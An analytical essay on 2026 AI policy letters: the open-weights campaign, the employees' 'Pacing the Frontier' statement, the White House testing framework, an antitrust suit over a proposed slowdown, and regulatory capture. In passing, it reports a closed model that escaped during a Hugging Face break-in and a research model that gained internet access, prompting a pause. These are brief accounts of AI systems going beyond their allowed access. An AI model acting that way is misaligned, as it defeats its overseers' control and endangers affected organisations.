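The signatories asked the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They did not name a bill, an agency or a rule, and the word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions. Shepard (2026) noted that they also did not mention China or Moonshot, although the reported restrictions were aimed at Chinese models. TechRadar found the letter vague enough to be read in several ways. Their request, like the trade associations' request that Clinton "begin anew" on encryption, could be satisfied by almost any policy short of a ban.

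They argued partly on economic grounds that a company that can download a model can avoid paying a frontier developer's prices for simple tasks, keep its data on its own machines, and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argued that openness improves security, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to study. Relying on a few closed models, they said, creates "single points of failure" that outsiders cannot inspect. Constantin observed that this turned the closed developers' own safety argument against them.

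The Hugging Face break-in gave the security argument some support, because the model that escaped was closed and had a well-funded owner. It is weaker evidence that publishing weights is safer. A company can shut down a model it runs itself, but the signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified copies are hard to trace.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that nobody yet knows whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from ordinary materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

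The letter was most specific about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The signatories called it a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern, and thought narrow laws and commercial arrangements could address it.

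Distillation takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. Anthropic says it lets Chinese developers build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow, partly defeating American chip controls. TechRadar reported that the White House was accusing China of stealing from Anthropic at the time. But a broad ban on distillation could also cover a start-up that trains a small model on outputs its supplier lets it use.

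Amodei and the signatories disagreed less about distillation than the public argument suggested. He wrote that he agreed with them on using targeted legal and commercial measures. His main concern was deterring industrial-scale distillation through policy, while theirs was protecting distillation, an ordinary technique, from a crackdown.

### How the list grew

Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, according to Willison, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave it much of its publicity. His first post on X was about the letter and drew more than 11 million views. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* credits him with rallying Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign.

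The original 25 signatories included makers of open models such as Meta and Mistral, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and sellers of hardware and cloud services. The list had 77 names by 27 July and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft. Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX joined, as did companies that mostly use other firms' AI, such as Siemens, Spotify and Uber. These customers backed the letter much as manufacturers and retailers had backed the encryption letters of the 1990s.

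Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend. Both sell closed models that compete with open ones, so a crackdown on open models could have helped them. But they risked little by signing, since the letter did not commit them to publishing anything. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It was accused of wanting a ban to protect its business, and refusing would have exposed Google and OpenAI to the same accusation.

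On 27 July Amodei denied the accusation. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not address his two main fears, because a hostile government could train a powerful model in secret for its army and police, and criminals would not obey a rule written for businesses. He supported chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

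### The August testing framework

On 3 August, ten days after the companies published their letter, the White House said it had finished its testing framework. It did not release the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials explained the framework to leading AI companies the next day, and most of what the public knows about it comes from reporters' anonymous sources.

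Under the framework, the government tests American closed models before release if they show state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity abilities. Ramkumar reported that companies would submit their models voluntarily, but executives thought it risky to refuse in case a safety problem emerged later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art.

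The White House's AI vetting framework exempts American open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption may not last, because the government could still review an open model that made a breakthrough in capability, according to Xinhua.

| Request in July | August framework, as reported |
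|---|---|
| Open-weights signatories: no premature restrictions on open models | No tests before release for American open-weight models |
| Open-weights signatories: computing power for start-ups and researchers, and shared training assets | Nothing reported |
| Anthropic: mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Voluntary tests for closed models only |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: tests before release by an industry-funded body under federal oversight | Tests before release by the government |

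The timing is consistent with the letter having worked. Officials were reportedly considering restrictions around 20 July, the companies objected on 24 July, and the final framework exempted American open models. But the signatories had not asked for this exemption. They had praised evaluation and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and voluntary testing hardly restricts a model. The restrictions reported before their letter concerned Chinese models, which the framework reportedly does not cover.

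The administration's earlier policy explains the exemption at least as well. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had already told agencies to encourage open-weight models and to help start-ups and academics obtain computing power. The year before, the Biden administration's Commerce Department had advised against restricting open weights. Officials also gave up little by exempting open models, because the framework covered only the most capable models and, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted, open models did not yet match the best American closed ones.

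The published accounts do not identify who proposed the exemption, or when. Officials had been working from the June order for two months, and companies were talking to them privately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed AI policy with the White House in July, and Huang had shown during the dispute over the H20 chip that he could take a request directly to Trump. While the framework and its drafts remain secret, outsiders cannot check whether the wording changed after 24 July.

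The signatories got part of what they wanted. Their letter plausibly influenced the outcome, but the evidence is weak because the administration would probably have favoured open models anyway. Nvidia and other American publishers of open models gained most directly, because their rivals with the strongest closed models now face a government test. Google and OpenAI signed the letter but are still subject to that test.

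### What the employees asked for

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do the work that improves AI systems, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control. Society might then need to slow development to gain time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do.

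The employees asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The 2023 pause letter had demanded an immediate halt, which did not happen, and the extinction statement that followed made no specific request. "Pacing the Frontier" falls between them, with a request specific enough that observers could tell whether a government had granted or refused it.

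The statement does not describe the tools. Some signatories offered ideas in their own comments, which the blogger thezvi collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted developers to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally, and governments to develop ways of verifying an international agreement. His colleague Dean Ball thought the United States and China could begin without waiting for other countries. The signatories also had different aims. Leo Gao, another OpenAI employee, wrote that companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, did not want development to stop.

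thezvi considered the mild wording a strength, because people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was necessary or that AI might kill everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, thought the employees had understated the danger. He complained that a phrase such as "address emerging risks" could refer to the recent break-ins or to the replacement of humanity. The ambiguity helped to recruit signatories, but it also left officials free to respond to the smaller problem.

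### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day the employees published it. It had 1,134 names, of which 267 were anonymous. The last column of the table shows estimates by the researcher Andrew Trask, which thezvi quotes. Trask used slightly later counts of signatories and took the number of staff from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Estimated share of staff |
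|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not estimated |
| Other companies | 18 | 2% | Not estimated |

Trask's estimate for Google is probably too high, because he seems to have used Google DeepMind's headcount, while some signatories worked in other parts of Google. The great majority of employees at every company did not sign, though many may never have seen the statement.

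The senior signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, was the main absentee.

thezvi also records that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its own research on AI systems improving themselves pointed to the same need. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the text, according to Axios. With two companies behind it, the statement was closer to a coalition letter than a list of individual names suggests.

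Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat from New Jersey, endorsed the statement on 4 August. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) cites the break-ins and calls for mandatory rules, which the employees had not requested. Altman also discussed pacing tools with the White House and wanted the government to control them, so that no single company would decide when to slow down. But the framework that officials finished that week covers the testing of individual models and, as far as is known, contains no way to slow research.

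The signatories have not gotten what they asked for so far, and there is no evidence that they influenced a rule. Gottheimer said the break-ins were the main reason for his support, and as one member of the House, he cannot commit the government to an international effort.

### The chief executives' proposal

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that they could improve safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to Fortune. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter.

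Amodei recognised that competitors who discussed their pace of work might break antitrust law. He wanted the government to mediate the talks, or at least permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but two days after the essay he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

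On social media, Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He claimed that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy" and questioned why the industry's leaders wanted regulation. Stigler's theory gives some basis for that suspicion, since established firms often gain from rules that burden newcomers. The support of four powerful rivals might have made the proposal credible to some officials, but it also made the proposal easier to portray as the work of a cartel. Trump's opposition was a serious obstacle because the executive branch includes the antitrust agencies and conducts American diplomacy.

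OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August it had announced a shorter pause that covered only some training. Both pauses applied only to the company's own models. OpenAI has since released the Astra models that Altman previewed to officials in July.

The chief executives have so far obtained neither a federal framework for slowing development nor a waiver, and there is no evidence that their proposal moved the administration towards either.

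### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers, and they are seeking an injunction and damages of three times the loss they can prove.

The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that independently make the same decision do not break it, so the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. They say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" through Amodei's essay, the other executives' replies and Lehane's remark, respectively. According to Stan, they have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, and rely on executives' public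 statements and press reports.

Their theory of harm is that a subscriber pays partly for improvements, so the subscription is worth less if the four companies agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to.

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine generally protects the companies' requests to government, so the plaintiffs lose little by not challenging them. Leaving them unchallenged also lets the plaintiffs use the request for a waiver as evidence. They argue that Amodei asked for the waiver because he knew the companies' talks might be illegal, and that the companies went ahead with the talks even though no agency or law had authorised them.

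That inference has weaknesses. A careful company might ask for a waiver even if it thought its plans were lawful, and the request suggests that Amodei wanted permission before certain conversations took place. Altman may have meant that OpenAI could start improving its own safety work without an exemption, not that it would agree to limit its progress. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns joint work, not just shared opinions. They would still need to show that this work included an agreement to slow down.

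The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if powerful companies controlled safety through private agreements. Even genuine fears may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The AI companies could answer that sharing safety research differs from agreeing to hold back their products.

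The case was less than three months old in early December. Amodei's proposed waiver has made little progress, and specialists have doubts about it. In November the US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might make safety talks less risky, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, whereas an exemption passed by Congress could.

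### The cryptography statement

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

They replied on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

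The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument resembles the companies' case against export controls in the 1990s, when they told the government that foreign competitors would supply whatever Americans could not. The argument is stronger here if other developers' models can find the same weaknesses, because a slowdown would then delay the people who need to repair the systems but not the attackers.

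Like the White House commitments of 2023, the statement followed a government request, and the companies did not ask for a rule. It is too early to judge the outcome, and there is no evidence yet that the statement has influenced policy. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept control of their research and offered the agency some of the caution it wanted.

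## Whose interests AI safety and openness letters serve

Both July 2026 appeals drew suspicion. Critics said Anthropic refused to sign the open-weights letter because limits on free models would protect its sales. Nvidia and Microsoft, which promoted that letter, sell the chips and computing power that free models run on. The arguments behind these suspicions go back to at least 2023.

### The charge against safety advocates

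On 6 June 2023, a week after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the investor Marc Andreessen published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He applied Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI regulation. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the Baptists were people spreading a "moral panic" about AI, and the bootleggers were those who took advantage of it. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source competitors.

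Andreessen had an interest of his own, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in the start-ups and open-source developers he wanted to compete freely. In a podcast from the same month, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), he argued that the free market should decide AI's future. He also used Yandle's theory to dismiss the Baptists' concern, although Yandle thought such alliances worked best when the concern was real.

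The R Street Institute, a think tank that organised a letter against California's SB 1047, also calls AI safety advocates the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation. It cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits that way. Companies that want a particular rule can therefore count on a public that is worried about AI.

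Thomas Metcalf made a more cautious argument in his 2025 article "AI safety and regulatory capture". In the abstract, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, he acknowledges wide support for safety rules but warns that powerful organisations could use them to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Metcalf for the view that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

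Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer had funded a privacy ballot initiative, and legislators rushed through their own law to head it off, using some wording from lobbyists. An early definition of personal information was so broad that it threatened many small advertising firms, while the largest platforms could argue that their practices fell outside the law. Industry groups tried to reshape the bill instead of killing it. Dickinson concludes that new technology rarely needs new law, because the realistic alternative to existing law is whatever Google would like. That goes too far, since he also accepts that the privacy law expanded people's rights.

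*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), by contrast, treats the same danger as a reason for governments to regulate early, because large companies may gain more influence over regulators as they grow and customers may find it harder to leave them.

Andreessen feared that safety advocacy would produce strict rules that only large companies could meet. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, worry that companies' safety work will help them avoid binding rules. They describe a loop in which companies say their tests of AI models are rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, and promise to add safeguards at that point. The companies also say that the science of testing is too young for detailed laws. Governments and companies then fund research to improve the tests, and the promises remain voluntary.

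OpenAI and Anthropic have called the science "nascent" when advising governments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote during the SB 1047 debate that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. A young science is a reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to avoid disclosure rules. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which is binding but mostly concerns disclosure.

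A company could support a law that makes its current practices the minimum for everyone, then oppose anything stricter.

### What policy experts said about capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy specialists in January and February 2024. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

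| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials, often at private meetings or social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who inform policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their systems or choose favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
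| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, speaking invitations or other favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the bodies that write rules or standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Coalition letters belong mainly to the first two channels. One interviewee, an expert at a technical research organisation, said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. A letter signed by rival companies is an easy way to show consensus, or to give the impression of it.

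These counts measure how often specialists mentioned a channel, not how much influence it had. The sample was also small and left out the people who do the lobbying. The findings still bear on Andreessen's argument, because most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to gain an advantage over competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought developers had not yet made enough money from their products to care about keeping rivals out, and the other said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

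The first of those reasons is out of date because the leading laboratories now sell their models on a large scale. The second still applies to anyone who wants to train a frontier model from scratch, but not to a start-up that adapts someone else's free model. A strict rule on open weights could put such a start-up out of business.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues define capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Both parts are hard to establish, because the interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. Tran and colleagues cite a similar warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching one group's wishes doesn't by itself prove capture.

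### Do the safety proposals protect incumbents?

Supporters of safety rules answer that the proposals mostly bind the companies accused of wanting protection. SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds so high that a two-person start-up would have had no duties under either, unless it spent heavily on further training a large model. Anthropic would have had to comply with SB 1047 but still gave it qualified support.

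These exemptions address the charge about start-ups better than the one about large rivals. Anthropic's main competitors include Meta, which has published the weights of capable models, and Chinese developers that do the same. A duty to prevent misuse is a heavier burden on developers that publish weights, as opponents of SB 1047 pointed out, so a rule that exempts every small company can still favour closed models over open ones.

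In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, large companies can absorb a fixed cost more easily than small ones. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices made law so that competitors have to catch up while they need not spend more on compliance. The endorsements of SB 53 fit this explanation, but the companies may simply have thought the practices were sensible.

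Another reply is that people with much less to gain share the companies' fears. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement. The 2024 employee letter supporting SB 1047 included staff of companies that opposed it. According to thezvi, OpenAI's Micah Carroll, who signed the 2026 pacing statement, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Geoff Penington, who also signed, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

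Employees have a financial interest too, since many own shares in their companies. But a ban on AI development would make those shares worth much less, so Carroll's remark is difficult to explain as a defence of OpenAI's profits. The academics, who are more independent of the laboratories, gave similar warnings. Their agreement is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence for any particular rule, because people who agree about a danger can disagree about the remedy.

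### Who gains when models are free

Andreessen's method applies equally well to the openness campaign. Free models complement chips, cloud computing and software in the sense George Stigler meant when he wrote about bread and butter. Suppose a bank pays a closed-model developer $100,000 a month, $40,000 of which covers computing. If the bank switches to a free model that needs the same computing power, its bill falls to $40,000. If the lower price leads it to use AI twice as much, it spends $80,000, all on computing. Sellers of chips and cloud services then receive twice as much as before, and the model developer receives nothing.

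The sellers gain only if customers use more AI or switch to them from a competitor. Nvidia has a further reason to favour free models, because they give it more customers. If there were only three or four closed laboratories, chip makers would depend on a few powerful buyers, some of which, like Google, design their own chips.

The first 25 signatories, listed in Nvidia's copy of the letter, fall roughly into the following groups. Several companies belong in more than one. Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM, for example, also publish their own models.

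| Group | First signatories | Likely gain from free models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | More demand for chips and servers |
| Cloud, hosting and infrastructure | Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Telnyx | More models for customers to run on their services |
| Developers of open models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to publish, and fewer duties |
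| Software and AI applications | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow | Cheaper models, and less dependence on one supplier |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they own shares in |
| Non-profit and advocacy groups | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Support for a cause they already promote |
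| Other | Arena, Mariana Minerals | Varies |

Nearly every company on the list either sells something used alongside AI models or buys models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open models strengthen security, speed up innovation and "enable sovereignty" (Fortune, 2026). Sovereignty here means that a country can run AI on its own terms. To do so, it needs its own data centres, which need chips of the kind Nvidia sells.

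The later signatories had less obvious motives. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed even though both mostly offer closed models. Google can still earn money from other companies' free models because it rents out computing power. OpenAI's benefit is harder to see, though it may have wanted to avoid the criticism that Anthropic received.

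### What openness changes

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, published the best-known critique of such campaigns in Nature in 2024. They accepted that open AI systems can be easier to inspect, reuse and adapt. But they argued that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread power more widely, because a few companies control the computing power, data and labour needed to train and run large models. Publishing can even strengthen the companies that do it, because outsiders then build tools and improvements that fit their systems.

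Yew and Judge draw on earlier work by the same researchers to show that the word "open" is vague. Companies have used it more as an "aspiration" or "marketing" than as a technical description. Meta called its Llama models open source, and several news outlets repeated the label, although critics disputed it. The label can have legal value. In 2021 Google asked EU officials to clarify that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts much of it. Yew and Judge argue that open releases, like safety tests, can therefore help companies avoid rules.

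Defenders of openness can accept much of this. Widder and colleagues show that free models do not reduce concentration in chips and data centres, but restricting them wouldn't either, and it would increase concentration in models. Competition among models is worth having even if Nvidia profits from it, because a customer who has the weights can move them to another cloud provider, while one who rents a closed model depends on its owner's prices and rules.

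Open weights also help researchers, who can study how a model works inside, test what happens after modification, and repeat another laboratory's experiment on the same version. The developer of a closed model can refuse such access or withdraw it. But academics often lack the computing power to work on large models, even those they can download, and Wei and colleagues found concern that this makes them dependent on companies. The open-weights signatories asked for more computing power for researchers, which would help universities and increase chip sales.

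In 2024 the Commerce Department, which sells no AI models, agreed with the openness campaign on security and advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It based that conclusion on the models available then, so the conclusion counts for less now that models can break into real companies' systems.

### Private lobbying and campaign money

Wei and colleagues write that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. The clearest case is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable models. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied in 2022 for lighter treatment under the EU AI Act.

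The two positions are compatible, because a company can want licences for dangerous future models and lighter rules for the products it already sells. But legislators who heard only Altman's testimony would have misjudged what OpenAI would accept in a bill. Google had reportedly sent similarly mixed messages on net neutrality in 2014.

OpenAI's position on open models also varied. According to Dickinson, it recommended in March 2025 that the US government ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights. Sixteen months later OpenAI signed the letter against premature restrictions on open models. It may have changed its mind, or it may distinguish between American and Chinese models, a distinction the letter left unclear.

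Few letters reveal the scale of private lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. One interviewee cited data showing that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with the industry.

Campaign spending is further evidence of what companies and their leaders want, because it costs far more than signing a letter. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology, and one of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate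 with candidates). It started with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta set up its own committees.

On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was at most a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding, although both groups could raise more. These sums are commitments and donations, not the groups' total spending on the 2026 elections.

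Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, place political donations within a wider pattern. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, including lobbying, contested readings of existing laws and campaigns to influence public debate. The most common justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. The last resembles the open-weights signatories' appeal to American leadership. The researchers counted what the articles reported and did not try to measure how much capture took place or what caused it.

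### Affiliations that signatories leave out

An expert's signature helps a campaign because the expert seems to have nothing to gain. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article in which 17 authors urged governments to base AI policy on strong evidence. Five of them had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were expressing personal views, but it did not name the companies.

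Casper and colleagues object that readers lacked information they needed to judge the article's argument. They do not show that these ties changed the argument, and a computer scientist could sincerely want more evidence before governments act. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. A study by Hemmerich and others, cited by Tran and colleagues, gives some support to this concern. It found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest.

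Safety advocates can have commercial ties too. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, while the center's political arm was sponsoring SB 1047. More safety regulation could have brought the company customers. After critics raised this in 2024, Hendrycks said he would give up his shares.

Signatories' shares, consulting fees and research grants can matter as much as a salary, but a list of employers would not show them. A letter's organisers could publish these interests beside each name with little work. Without that information, readers cannot tell from the list of names which professors advise a laboratory.

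### Reading the two letters of July 2026

People usually find a statement more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. For example, a chip maker's request for fewer limits on chips is weak evidence about whether the limits are wise, but a request for more would deserve attention. Five questions help in judging how far a coalition letter goes against its signatories' interests.

1. **Does the request bind the signatories?** A company that asks for a duty it would have to meet has accepted a cost. One that asks the government to leave it alone has not.
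2. **Would it cost them more than their rivals?** A rule can bind a company and still help it, if its competitors would find compliance harder.
3. **Who abstained?** A missing competitor may expect to lose from the request, or may have noticed something in the wording.
4. **What did they leave out?** The subject that the signatories avoid is often the one on which they disagree, or the one that would cost them money.
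5. **Does their private lobbying agree?** Disclosure records, leaked documents and political donations can confirm a public position or contradict it.

| Question | Open-weights letter | Pacing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Binds the signatories? | No. It asks for support and for no premature restrictions. | Not yet. It asks for tools that could later slow their employers. |
| Costs them more than rivals? | No for most. Google and OpenAI gave up a possible advantage over open competitors. | Unclear. A slowdown would cost the leaders growth but might preserve their lead. |
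| Who abstained? | Anthropic | Nearly everyone at SpaceX's AI business |
| What is missing? | China, and who is responsible when someone misuses a published model | When to slow down, who would decide, and what companies should do meanwhile |
| Does private lobbying agree? | Yes for Nvidia. OpenAI had earlier sought a ban on DeepSeek's models. | Partly. Anthropic funds candidates who favour safeguards, while Brockman's committee opposed the author of New York's safety law. |

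Most companies that signed the open-weights letter would benefit from the policy it requested, so their signatures are weak evidence that the policy is right. Google's and OpenAI's signatures are only slightly more informative, because signing committed them to nothing. Anthropic's absence is ambiguous. The company stood to gain from limits on open models, yet Amodei said he did not want a ban and asked for mandatory tests that would also apply to Anthropic's models.

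The pacing statement is harder to explain by self-interest. Its signatories invited their government to develop ways of restraining the industry that pays them. If AI research is about to speed up greatly, the leading laboratories have the most to lose from a slowdown. But an agreement that slowed everyone equally would also keep rivals from catching up with them, so the subscribers' antitrust suit over the executives' later proposal deserves a serious answer. The statement doesn't set a pace or commit any company to anything, so its signatories gave up far less than they would have by supporting a slowdown.

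A company could also pass this test by asking for a burden it never expected to bear. Repeated behaviour is harder to fake. Anthropic has supported two laws that bind it, backed chip controls that restrict its foreign competitors, and asked lawmakers to weaken parts of SB 1047. That record is consistent with a company that takes the danger seriously and also looks after its business.

### Why a self-interested request can still be right

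When signatories stand to gain from a policy, their claims need checking but may still be true. The software companies that fought key escrow in the 1990s wanted foreign sales. Independent cryptographers, who had no products to export, agreed with them that storing copies of everyone's encryption keys would create new security risks. European companies that asked to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules stood to save money, but the technical standards they needed were missing.

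Other claims proved wrong when checked. Before raising the computer export limit in 2002, for example, US officials accepted industry's prediction that powerful servers would soon be widely available. Auditors later found that prediction mostly wrong.

Wei and colleagues recommend changes that would make governments less dependent on such accounts: more technical expertise in government and civil society, research funding that does not come from companies, stronger transparency and ethics rules, and better access to policymakers for civil-society groups. These changes would also help officials judge companies' advice, whether it is good or bad.

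Officials can also pursue a letter's sound aim without adopting the version that most benefits its signatories. For example, they could fund computing power for universities without exempting every open model from tests, or develop ways to verify a slowdown without letting four companies agree privately on how fast to work. In each case a public agency would set the terms, and the companies would lose some of the advantage that made the request suspicious.

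Several claims in the two letters can be checked. Tests before release could show how much a new open model would help an attacker, which would settle part of the argument between Amodei and the open-weights signatories. The employees' warning that AI may soon automate AI research depends largely on facts inside their companies, such as how much of the work AI already does and how quickly that share is growing. Casper and colleagues argue that governments should begin with rules that bring out such evidence. Requiring companies to disclose these facts would give the public a better basis for judging the warning than the number of signatures.
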